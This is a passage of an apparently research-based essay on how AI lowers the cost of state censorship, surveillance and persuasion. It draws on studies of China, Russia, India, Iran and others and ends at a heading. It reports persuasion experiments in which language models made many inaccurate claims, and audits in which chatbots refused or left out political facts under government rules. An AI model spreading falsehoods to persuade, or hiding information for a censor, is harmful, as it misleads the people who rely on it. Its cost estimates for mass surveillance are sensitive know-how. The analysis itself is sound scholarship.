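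The web also contains state propaganda. According to Fortune (2026), researchers studying how Chinese propaganda gets into training data identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset for training models. Propaganda may teach a model what the government approves of, which would be useful to a censor, and may also make the government's view seem more widely shared than it is.

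Under a Chinese national standard, providers of generative AI services should exclude from training any data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". The standard is meant to stop chatbots giving forbidden answers, but a model trained this way will have seen less of the speech that a censor wants it to recognise. A company could avoid this problem by using a foreign open-weight model or by training a separate model for internal use.

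New forms of protest are harder to censor. In late 2022 people in China held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid restrictions, and a model could not have learned from earlier text what a picture of a blank sheet meant that week. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that the movement had grown for months despite extensive censorship. But the protests happened before most of today's language models existed, so they don't show how well those models would detect a new symbol. A current model might infer the meaning from the surrounding comments, and even a simple program would detect thousands of people posting the same odd picture. An official could then describe the symbol to the model in one sentence. That might end the protesters' advantage within hours, instead of the days needed to label examples.

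Yang's finding thus probably applies less to a well-instructed language model than to the classifier in the experiment. How much less is uncertain, because Yadav and colleagues got weak results without examples, which shows that general knowledge of the world doesn't automatically include a government's rules. Rulers also can't use a model to learn opinions that people never express, so they would still have trouble finding out what the public really thinks.

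### India's three-hour rule

Governments rarely pay for all of this themselves. Chinese websites must censor their users at their own expense, and the authorities may fine them or shut them down if they don't. Democracies also place duties on platforms. On 10 February 2026, India's government gave platforms three hours to remove content after an official request, down from 36. The rule took effect ten days later and covers all content, not just material made with AI (The Wire, 2026). The authorities can order platforms to remove anything that is illegal under any Indian law (Hairsine, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*, 2026).

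Many of these orders go through Sahyog, a home ministry portal that lets many agencies and state governments send removal notices. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the process has no hearings, independent review or public disclosure. The February amendment also widened platforms' duties to detect material themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

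The technology lawyer Akash Karmakar told Reuters that the three-hour limit was "practically impossible", Digital Rights Monitor reported. The number of orders may be manageable. Meta restricted more than 28,000 items in India after government requests in the first half of 2025, or about 155 a day. Ten lawyers working each day could handle that many if each item took half an hour. It is harder to have the right person awake, find out what a post refers to, and challenge a doubtful order within three hours.

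AI saves little work in finding such a post, because an official has already found it, but AI can help the platform remove copies. Under a three-hour limit, the platform's cheapest and safest course is to obey every order automatically, which requires hardly any AI. The government then saves money because nobody outside it judges whether the order was lawful, and users are harmed by the mistakes.

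### China's security budget

China's spending on "stability maintenance", its term for public security work, has not clearly fallen, although one might expect it to if AI had made control much cheaper. Law says it remains uncertain whether AI has reduced these costs significantly, and cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that they came to 1,331.7 billion yuan ($198.5 billion) in 2019. That was more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion yuan.

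However, the total is a poor test of how AI affects censorship. Even the full team of 174,000 reviewers would cost less than 1 percent of it, and in China most of their wages would come from companies rather than the security budget. The state could therefore automate all its online censorship without visibly changing the total. The estimate also covers a single year, before today's language models existed, so it can't show a trend. Better evidence would be how many reviewers large platforms employ, how many posts they check and how many they wrongly remove.

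Even so, AI might not make censorship cheaper. Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the 2013 study, said in a conversation published by Truex that the overall effect on cost is unknown, because the models that help a government sort information also produce much more of it. If automated writing increased the messages from one billion to three billion a day, the same 1 percent error rate would produce 30 million false positives a day, and checking them would take about 5,200 reviewers.

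## What AI does to the cost of surveillance

Surveillance has four stages: collecting data, reading it, linking it to a person, and acting on it. A censor only has to recognise a forbidden post, but the police also have to find out who wrote it. AI has made reading far cheaper and some kinds of linking cheaper too. It saves much less on police, courts and prisons, and may increase their workload.

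China connected the four stages before modern AI existed. Its Ministry of Public Security started the Golden Shield Project in 1998, and the first phase gave local police linked population databases, including a list of residents considered a threat to stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports scanned identity documents. When someone on the list who was known for taking complaints to higher authorities booked a ticket to Beijing, the system automatically alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey (Xu, 2020, *To Repress or to Co-opt?*). Checking the booking against the list cost almost nothing, but the system did not reduce the cost of sending officers.

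### What the Stasi needed people for

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, did nearly all of this by hand. By 1988 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or informers, according to the Stasi Records Archive. In a country of roughly 16.5 million people, that was one employee for every 180 inhabitants, or one for every 59 if informers are included. At the same ratios, a country of 90 million would need nearly 500,000 employees and more than a million informers.

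Stasi informers reported what people said in private, and officers summarised wiretapped conversations. Linking these records was laborious. The Stasi Records Archive holds 111 kilometres of documents, including about 12 kilometres of file cards from some 5,700 card indexes. An officer who wanted everything on one person might have had to search several indexes. A database can do that in seconds without AI. AI helps when records don't match neatly, for example when a name is spelled three ways or a photograph has no name attached.

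The comparison exaggerates how many jobs AI could replace. The Stasi's employees included a regiment that guarded party and government buildings, and some informers heard things that people would never have said on a phone. Today people write down much of what they once said only to friends, so software has more to analyze. But it still can't capture a conversation in a kitchen with no phone or microphone.

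Digital surveillance may also do rulers less political damage than surveillance in person. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, ran a survey experiment with college students in two regions of China, varying what they were told about surveillance operations. Digital surveillance harmed their trust in other people less than in-person surveillance did, plausibly because an informer might be a classmate. Older people may react differently, but the result suggests that rulers can watch more people digitally before the surveillance causes resentment.

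### Reading calls and posts

The work of listening to phone calls used to severely limit surveillance. During martial law in Poland in the early 1980s, the authorities tapped phones openly, but the secret police did not have the resources to monitor every conversation.

Suppose 90 million people each spend ten minutes a day on the phone. With two people on each call, that makes 450 million minutes of conversation, or 7.5 million hours. The table assumes that listeners earn $500 a month, machine transcription costs ten cents an hour, and a minute of speech is about 200 tokens. It uses the same two token prices as the censorship estimate and leaves out the model's instructions, which many calls can share.

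| Task | Daily workload | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| People listen to every call | 940,000 listeners | $5.6 billion |
| Software transcribes every call | 7.5 million hours | $274 million |
| Model reads the transcripts at $4.40 per million tokens | 90 billion tokens | $145 million |
| Small model reads them at $0.10 per million tokens | 90 billion tokens | $3.3 million |

Transcription plus a small model would cost about 5 percent as much as 940,000 listeners. As with censorship, the saving is partly hypothetical, because no state employed that many listeners. The table also leaves out the cost of interception equipment, storage, and the staff who follow up on what the model flags.

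Russia already intercepts calls on this scale. Its SORM system, which the FSB has used since the 1990s, records calls and texts and stores intercepted data for years. The Insider reports that software now transcribes the calls in real time, but gives no figures for volume or accuracy. Machine translation should also save work, by letting an officer in the capital read messages in a regional language. It will save less work with Uyghur and Tibetan, because the models are weaker in those languages.

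There is less evidence that security services use language models to read what they collect. One of the better-documented attempts failed. The FSB department that deals with political opposition commissioned Mikord, a company in Kazan, to build a system called Pauk ("spider") that would collect Russian and foreign news, combine it with secret FSB files, pick out activists and forecast protests. According to The Insider, the developers could not build a stable service that worked across the open and closed networks and with complex language models. The FSB suspended the project, and duty officers still write the daily summaries with help from older collection tools. Language models can summarise news articles, so the difficulty probably lay in connecting the model to secret records. Mikord had also won state contracts through ties to former officials, and a more capable contractor might have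 succeeded.

Other governments are working on similar tools. Turkey has begun developing an AI service to profile people who may have links to terrorist organisations. Belarusian security services run software that continuously collects messages, reactions and comments from Telegram and compares them with state databases. Older classifiers could do much of this work, so it is unclear from these descriptions whether either system uses a large language model to analyse text. OpenAI has banned accounts that asked its models for help with tools for monitoring social media. Those requests are evidence of demand, but not of a working system.

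End-to-end encryption still prevents all these tools from reading the text of private messages. The police can get round it by seizing a phone, infecting it with spyware or persuading someone in the group to talk, but each method takes separate effort for every target. AI helps only afterwards, when it can summarise years of messages from a single phone in minutes.

### From a face to a name

A face-recognition program turns a photograph into a list of numbers and compares that list with lists made from other photographs. If two lists are similar enough, the program reports a match. Police can then photograph a stranger in a crowd and search for the face in a national register of identity photographs, which no human team could do by eye.

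Searching a large register for a face produces many false matches. A program that wrongly matched only one pair of faces in a million would return about 90 wrong people from a register of 90 million, as well as the right person if they were in it. Investigators can shorten the list by checking which of the candidates' phones were nearby.

After the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, Turkish security services compared street footage with photographs on social media. The Insider reports that this helped them identify and detain about 2,000 protesters and journalists, many of whom had presumably posted the photographs themselves. In Belarus, security services searched pictures and video of the 2020 and 2021 marches, and arrested people years after they had taken part. A state that keeps its footage can therefore wait for better software before trying to identify the people in it.

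AI can analyze a camera's video only once the camera is connected to the software. Russia had about 15 million cameras in May 2026, but only about 7 percent used AI. The government plans a national video platform at an estimated cost of 2 billion rubles ($24.2 million), or about $1.60 per camera. That can hardly cover new cameras, network links and continuous analysis of all the video, so the full cost is probably much higher.

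### Laws that attach a name

When the law requires people to show identification to buy a SIM card, as in Pakistan, the operator can attach a name to every call, every mast the phone uses and every site name it looks up, before the police have any reason to look for that person. The state can then find the name with a simple lookup, which needs no face recognition and hardly any computing power.

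Social media accounts are harder to link to people, who can use false names. Turkey has proposed making users log in through e-Devlet, the state's online services portal, which already holds their identities. A platform might then hold each user's verified identity, or a code that the state could convert into one. If existing accounts had to comply, years of anonymous posts could be linked to real names in a single day. How much the state learned would depend on what the platform stored and whether it had to hand that over. A check that passed on only a user's age would reveal far less.

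People register for state-backed messengers such as Russia's Max with phone numbers. If the company running the service can read the messages, the state may be able to get both the text and the sender's identity from that company.

Errors in the records limit all these systems. A father may register SIM cards for the whole family, a shopkeeper may sell cards registered to strangers, and friends may share an account. An identity check at registration doesn't prove who wrote a particular message. Joining databases can also copy a wrong name from the phone register into the police file and the travel blacklist.

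Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera as well as systems in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. They found that merging administrative data for policing was one of the main features that enabled authoritarian practices. A tax or housing record costs the police little if another department has already collected it.

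### Nine hundred thousand false alarms

As with messages, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it looks for rare people. Suppose a country has *N* people, of whom *n* are organising protests. The system flags a share *s* of the organisers and, wrongly, a share *f* of everyone else. The chance that a flagged person really is an organiser is

*sn* / (*sn* + *f*(*N* − *n*)).

Suppose a population of 90 million includes 10,000 organisers, and the system flags 99 percent of the organisers (*s*) and 1 percent of everyone else (*f*). It raises 9,900 true alarms and about 900,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 92 is right. Raising *s* to 100 percent would add just 100 true alarms, which hardly helps. Lowering *f* to 0.01 percent would reduce the false alarms to about 9,000, and roughly half of all alarms would then be right.

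An error rate that low is more plausible for checking whether two photographs show the same face than for predicting who will organise a protest. The police have few confirmed organisers to train a system on, and organisers try to look like everyone else. Wrongful flags also accumulate when the system runs repeatedly. At an error rate of 0.01 percent a day, with errors falling on people at random, it would wrongly flag about 3.2 million different people in a year.

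The police can check alarms before acting on them. Spending an hour on each of the 910,000 alarms in the first case would occupy about 455 officers for a year, which is affordable for a country of 90 million. Sending two officers to spend a day on each would occupy about 7,300. A second program could also shorten the list, but only if it didn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both relied on the same wrongly registered SIM card, they would flag the same innocent person. Sania and colleagues found that users often failed to follow review procedures, so officers might approve whatever the system flagged.

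A state that has to prove its cases in independent courts can't do much with a list on which 99 percent of the people are innocent, but a state that tolerates wrongful arrests can use it, because most of the harm from a mistake falls on the person arrested. The threat of punishment can still deter people even though nearly everyone the police punish has done nothing. In the example, an organiser has a 99 percent chance of being flagged and anyone else has a 1 percent chance, so keeping out of politics is much safer.

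But a state can't ignore false alarms entirely. Holding 900,000 innocent people at an assumed $5 a day each would cost $4.5 million a day, and their employers would lose workers. Their relatives might also turn against the government. Xu cites research finding that indiscriminate repression provokes backlash and deters people less than repression aimed at particular opponents. A cautious ruler might therefore use the list for milder measures, such as travel bans or police visits.

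### Face recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gives the best evidence so far of what happens when police buy AI. It combines 9,267 reported episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. From nearly three million contracts, it identifies 28,023 that public security agencies signed with companies producing face-recognition AI.

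They first looked at how local governments responded to unrest in prefectures, which usually contain several counties. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures typically vary), purchases of face-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Testing whether the purchases worked is harder. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. To avoid this problem, the economists built a measure of conditions that make protests more likely, combining local weather with whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest where police had already acquired more AI.

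These conditions led to less unrest where the police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in these conditions increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. An additional standard deviation of police AI reduced that effect by about a quarter, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better-run local governments.

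Police who had both AI and cameras reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. This fits the idea that the work of reviewing the material collected had limited surveillance, since extra footage is little use to police who can't search it.

Police departments may also have saved money on staff. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrolling. But the force may not have shrunk if fewer officers were also leaving, and Beraja and colleagues did not calculate whether any savings on wages covered the cost of the technology.

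The study has other limits. A purchasing contract doesn't show how police used the product, and places that bought more AI may have differed in ways the tests missed. The reports of unrest come from news coverage, some of it state-controlled. The economists say that China does not yet owe its political stability mainly to AI. PRIO points out that dissent recorded by the China Dissent Monitor has continued to rise. This rise is compatible with the study's findings, because AI could prevent some protests while unpaid wages and seized land cause more. The *AI-tocracy* data end before today's language models, so they can't show what effect reading messages automatically has.

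### More arrests and slower welfare spending

If surveillance makes it cheaper to find opponents, a government may spend more on repressing them. In Xu's theory, when people hide their opinions, a ruler can't tell radicals, who might organise a protest, from moderates, who might join one. The ruler can discourage the moderates from joining by spending on welfare and public services for everyone, which political scientists call co-optation. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, locking up a few of them is cheaper than co-optation.

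Xu tested this by comparing about 3,000 Chinese counties and urban districts, which the Golden Shield Project reached at different times. About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Public security spending rose 11.6 percent more in counties that had the system than in those that did not yet have it. Using a second method, which accounted for earlier spending, Xu found a difference of 3.6 percent, and treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, so the increase in county spending was mainly in ordinary spending on police, prosecutors and courts.

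The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a database kept by a US congressional commission. The average county had 0.13 new prisoners a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, nearly doubling the rate. Across the pilot counties, that comes to about 60 extra prisoners a year, although the database misses cases that nobody outside China heard about.

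Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 percent larger than the rise in security spending, although the education difference was not statistically significant. If Xu's explanation is right, surveillance led local governments to spend more on police and less on keeping the public content, so a rising security budget alone doesn't show that control became more expensive.

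The spending data stop in 2007, two years after the first group finished, and both phases began before most of today's AI existed. By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the other counties. Xu suggests the pilot counties may already have arrested most of their dissidents, or people may have learned to hide from the system.

Fear of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China follow rules partly by leading them to police themselves and watch one another. The effect weakens as people get used to surveillance and reassess the risk of disobeying. A government might then have to punish more people to keep the threat credible.

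Some punishments cost the state very little to impose. The Insider reports that Iranian software identifies women without headscarves, then issues fines, blocks bank accounts and sends court summonses without direct police involvement. This automation works only when the state has identified the person correctly and can impose the penalty through a database. The state still needs officers to break up a meeting or search a flat.

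In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei attributed control in China more to the ruling party's human organisation than to face recognition and location tracking. PRIO likewise describes a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police that existed long before the digital tools. These people know who has a grievance and can visit them at home, which makes computer alerts much more useful.

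### Surveillance for export

Governments without China's organisation can still buy the technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI, mainly face recognition, between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. Prices are known for about 5 percent of the deals, and among those the median was $22.5 million for Chinese sales and $21.5 million for others. For $22.5 million, a government could pay about 3,750 watchers $500 a month for a year, but the price of the system may not include the staff and electricity needed to run it.

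The economists compared sales of surveillance AI with sales of other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to see whether political systems made a difference. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its other exports. American sales had no such clear pattern.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. Their purchases did not rise in the two years beforehand, and the pattern did not appear in purchases by mature democracies or purchases from the United States. Similarly, local police inside China bought AI after protests. Unrest also led governments to buy more Chinese weapons, so the surveillance AI was probably part of a wider effort to strengthen control.

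The data on these deals come mostly from company announcements and press reports, so they omit secret contracts and may include systems that never worked well. They also cover some ordinary uses, such as security on a bridge. Of the 21 countries that bought more during periods of high unrest, one later became a democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. Those numbers are small, and many of these governments were weakening their elections at the same time, so the difference can't be attributed to AI.

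## What AI does to state persuasion

Persuasion tries to change what people think, or at least what they talk about, while censorship and surveillance limit what they read and say. AI gives a government three ways to persuade: writing posts in bulk, holding a separate conversation with each person, and influencing the answers people get from chatbots. Governments used human writers to post in bulk long before language models existed.

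### Changing the subject

King, Pan and Roberts (2017) found in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* that people who posted under false names for the Chinese government mostly tried to change the subject rather than argue the government's side. They avoided controversial issues and arguments with sceptics, and praised China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history and other symbols of the regime. Academics and journalists had long suspected the government of hiring as many as two million people to write such posts, but most had assumed that they argued its case. The writers produced up to 448 million comments a year, according to Privacy International's *Chinese government social media programme seeks to distract the public*.

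AI could do this work cheaply. If a person needs a minute to write each comment, writing 448 million comments in a year would take about 3,700 full-time writers. At $500 a month each, they would cost about $22 million. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) lists one commercial model's price as $15 per million output tokens. At 50 tokens each, the comments would cost about $336,000.

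But $22 million was already a trivial sum for the Chinese state, so the saving probably matters less than the fact that AI lets the writers answer every critic individually, in any major language. It is less clear whether a government would want to do this, since arguing keeps a complaint in view in a way that cheerful distraction doesn't.

A state also needs accounts to publish its posts and people to read them. It can make domestic platforms tolerate its fake accounts, but foreign platforms try to remove them, and OpenAI has banned users who ran influence campaigns with its models. X's head of product has alleged that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform, but *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) treats the figure as unconfirmed. Even if the figure is correct, most of those accounts could have no readers.

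### The GoLaxy documents

The fullest evidence of a more ambitious system comes from 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson made them public in August 2025. GoLaxy grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the documents describe its main product, GoPro, as China's answer to Western information operations (The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026)). The company publicly offers to gather data and analyse opinion. According to the New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it claims in the documents that it can also reshape opinion for the Chinese government and target individual internet users. The plan combined humanlike bots with psychological profiles of their targets.

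AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169* lists three reported activities by GoLaxy. In 2020, GoLaxy monitored 180,000 Twitter accounts to help counter opposition to Hong Kong's National Security Law. In 2022 and 2023, it used what appear to be fake Facebook accounts to spread praise for China's zero-Covid policy. In late 2023, it allegedly advised on messages to weaken Taiwan's ruling party before an election. Only the Facebook campaign clearly involved posting to the public, and it began around the time ChatGPT was released, so people or older software may have written much of it.

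Accounts of the documents differ on how certain it is that GoLaxy has deployed its technology. Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the company had already deployed it in Hong Kong and Taiwan and might be preparing to expand into the United States. Vanderbilt University (2025) wrote only that the company had "apparently deployed" it. The documents indicate that GoLaxy has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly (Defense One, 2025).

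The documents are good evidence that Chinese state bodies had a supplier offering individually targeted persuasion. They are weak evidence that it worked, because the reports don't establish whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind, and a company selling propaganda software has reason to exaggerate in its pitch. The reports also don't establish how many messages a language model wrote or what the campaigns cost.

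### Experiments with conversation

Researchers have tested whether conversation with an AI can change political opinions, though only on volunteers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The models tried to move them towards a set position, and a control group had no such conversation. A ten-point effect means that average agreement rose by ten points, not that a tenth of the participants changed sides.

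The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the argument to the person, which GoLaxy made a selling point, added less than half a point on average and never more than one. Packing the conversation with information helped most. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

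In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30 percent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making the models persuasive rather than the reason they persuaded, since telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. For governments, the more important result may be that extra training raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A state can run such a model on its own computers, so no foreign company can deny it access.

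In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change people's choice of candidate, which is harder to shift. They randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and models in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by around ten points. These effects were larger than those of typical video adverts, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a hidden campaign might do better or worse.

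Governments already have human persuaders, so it is more useful to compare AI with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders ranged from crowd workers to world champion debaters, and the best could win £1,000. The control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

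| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its speed and length to those of the debaters, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as they were. Participants were poor judges of accuracy, as their sense that the other side had made things up had almost no connection with the share of claims that were false.

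In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, so a government that wanted to maintain a shift in opinion would have to keep repeating the conversations.

### The cost of one changed mind

Of the people in the 2026 experiments who began by opposing a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, 16.5 percentage points more than after talking to a human. The human persuaders had some effect too, so the AI's effect compared with no persuasion at all was probably larger than 16.5 points. Using that figure as a cautious estimate, the cost of moving one opponent is

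(*c* + *a*) ÷ (*e* × *k*)

where *c* is the cost of running the model for one conversation, *a* the cost of getting someone to take part, *e* the share of opponents moved (0.165), and *k* the share of the effect that survives.

The AI wrote about 6.5 replies of 294 words each, or about 2,500 tokens. It also had to reread the conversation before each reply, for a total of about 11,000 tokens if its instructions are 500 tokens long. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the prices Yadav and colleagues list for a 2025 model, *c* is about seven cents. The table sets *a* at either zero or $10 an hour for the 14 minutes a typical conversation lasted. The last column sets *k* at 14 percent, the share of the average shift that survived, and assumes that changes of side fade at the same rate.

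| What the state pays for | Per conversation | Per opponent moved | Per opponent still moved months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only | $0.07 | $0.44 | $3 |
| The model and the person's time | $2.40 | $15 | $104 |

The experiment used different models from the one priced here, and some cost more, but even if *c* were ten times higher, it would add only 65 cents to the $2.40. Nearly all the cost is in getting someone to discuss politics with an AI model for 14 minutes.

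*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from two other experiments and a simulation. Including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaigning, but ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

The savings on labour depend on whom the AI replaces. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £33 per conversation. An untrained government clerk on $500 a month would cost about 66 cents per conversation. The AI would be only nine times cheaper than the clerk, though it would probably persuade far more people.

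### People who cannot hear a reply

The participants in these experiments lived in democracies, volunteered for the study and were exposed to opposing opinions again afterwards. People in a country with a censored internet differ in all three respects. Some of these differences would make persuasion more effective, and others would make it less effective.

Censorship may make people easier to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, the AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. A censor can keep people from learning about an issue and from looking up the AI's claims. The effect weakened over the following months, possibly in part because participants heard the other side again. If so, a state that silences the other side would keep more of the effect. But people also forget, and no experiment has separated the two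 explanations.

On the other hand, people under censorship have usually heard the government's arguments many times. If AI persuades mainly by giving people new information, it should have less effect on those who have watched state television all their lives. They may also distrust anything that sounds official, and more claims won't convince workers that they have been paid when they haven't. Someone who suspects that the police can read the chat has good reason to agree with whatever the chatbot argues, so the state would record a success and learn nothing about that person's opinion. This is an example of Wintrobe's version of the dictator's dilemma, in which people's fear of a ruler keeps him from learning what they think of him.

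The experiments therefore show that AI can out-argue people in text, and they give a plausible range for its effect on a willing listener. Applying the numbers in the table to an unwilling listener in Tehran or Ürümqi would be guesswork.

### What chatbots leave out

A government that influences a popular chatbot has little difficulty getting people's attention, and doesn't have to pay for it, because they come to the chatbot with questions they want answered.

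China's 2023 rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could sway public opinion. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They counted a short answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase that models use to decline. Among the Chinese models, when asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time.

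Wrong answers can do more damage than refusals, because a user who is refused at least knows that something is missing. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers left out every key fact, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive questions, which counts against the explanation that Chinese models are simply worse. Chinese models may also have learned from censored text, but asking in English instead of Chinese made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, so the language of the training text can't explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the test to predate the 2023 rules. This is consistent with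 regulation being the cause, but Pan and Xu say their comparison doesn't prove it.

Other audits of DeepSeek give different rates because they measure different things. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out with its final answers, using 646 topics from articles that Chinese censors had removed. R1 gave no answer on 1.9 percent of the topics. On another 11.1 percent, its reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. This method misses answers that name the topic and then repeat the official line, which may be the most common kind of censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and other models did not. R1 gave a stock statement of the official position in 97.3 percent of these cases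 and refused in only 2.7 percent. Because the prompts were chosen for being censored, these figures show how R1 censors but not how often. A downloaded copy of R1 also censored, so running the model in another country does not remove the censorship.

Chatbots made outside China also censor. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. Russian models refused to answer most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its normal safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other rich countries. Baidu's model rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left things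 out. The finding about Baidu's omissions rests on few cases, because only nine of the 57 Chinese figures had an accusation or achievement that met the 80 percent threshold.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence chatbots it has no power to regulate, because they learn from text on the open web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found wording from Chinese state media in 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents in the CulturaX dataset, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing official sites from the data would leave most of the material in place.

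Researchers tested whether state-scripted news changes a model's answers by further training an open-weight model on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Commercial models show a similar pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges who did not know which was which picked the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time.

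The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of a language, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. Messing, a co-author, repeated the test on newer models and found that the pattern persisted, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. A correlation across countries can have other causes, such as ordinary citizens censoring what they write, but the training experiment makes state media a plausible cause.

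The supply of AI training text is also shifting in governments' favour. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that outlets under editorial control produced 39 percent of the English-language state media pages in a large web collection in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. The latest jump came mostly from independent public broadcasters blocking the programs that collect training data. The 93 percent should be read with some caution because the "controlled" group now includes the American government's Voice of America, and state media of all kinds make up less than 1 percent of the English pages. State media from various countries supply a much larger share in small languages, including 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones.

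Many chatbots also search for documents before responding, which gives state media a second way to influence their answers. When Li and colleagues had four older models answer questions about disputed territories using one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims. Using the media of all the rival claimants made answers more consistent across languages, but no more accurate. A government therefore gains most when its outlets are the only ones a chatbot can find in a given language.

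### Removing the rivals

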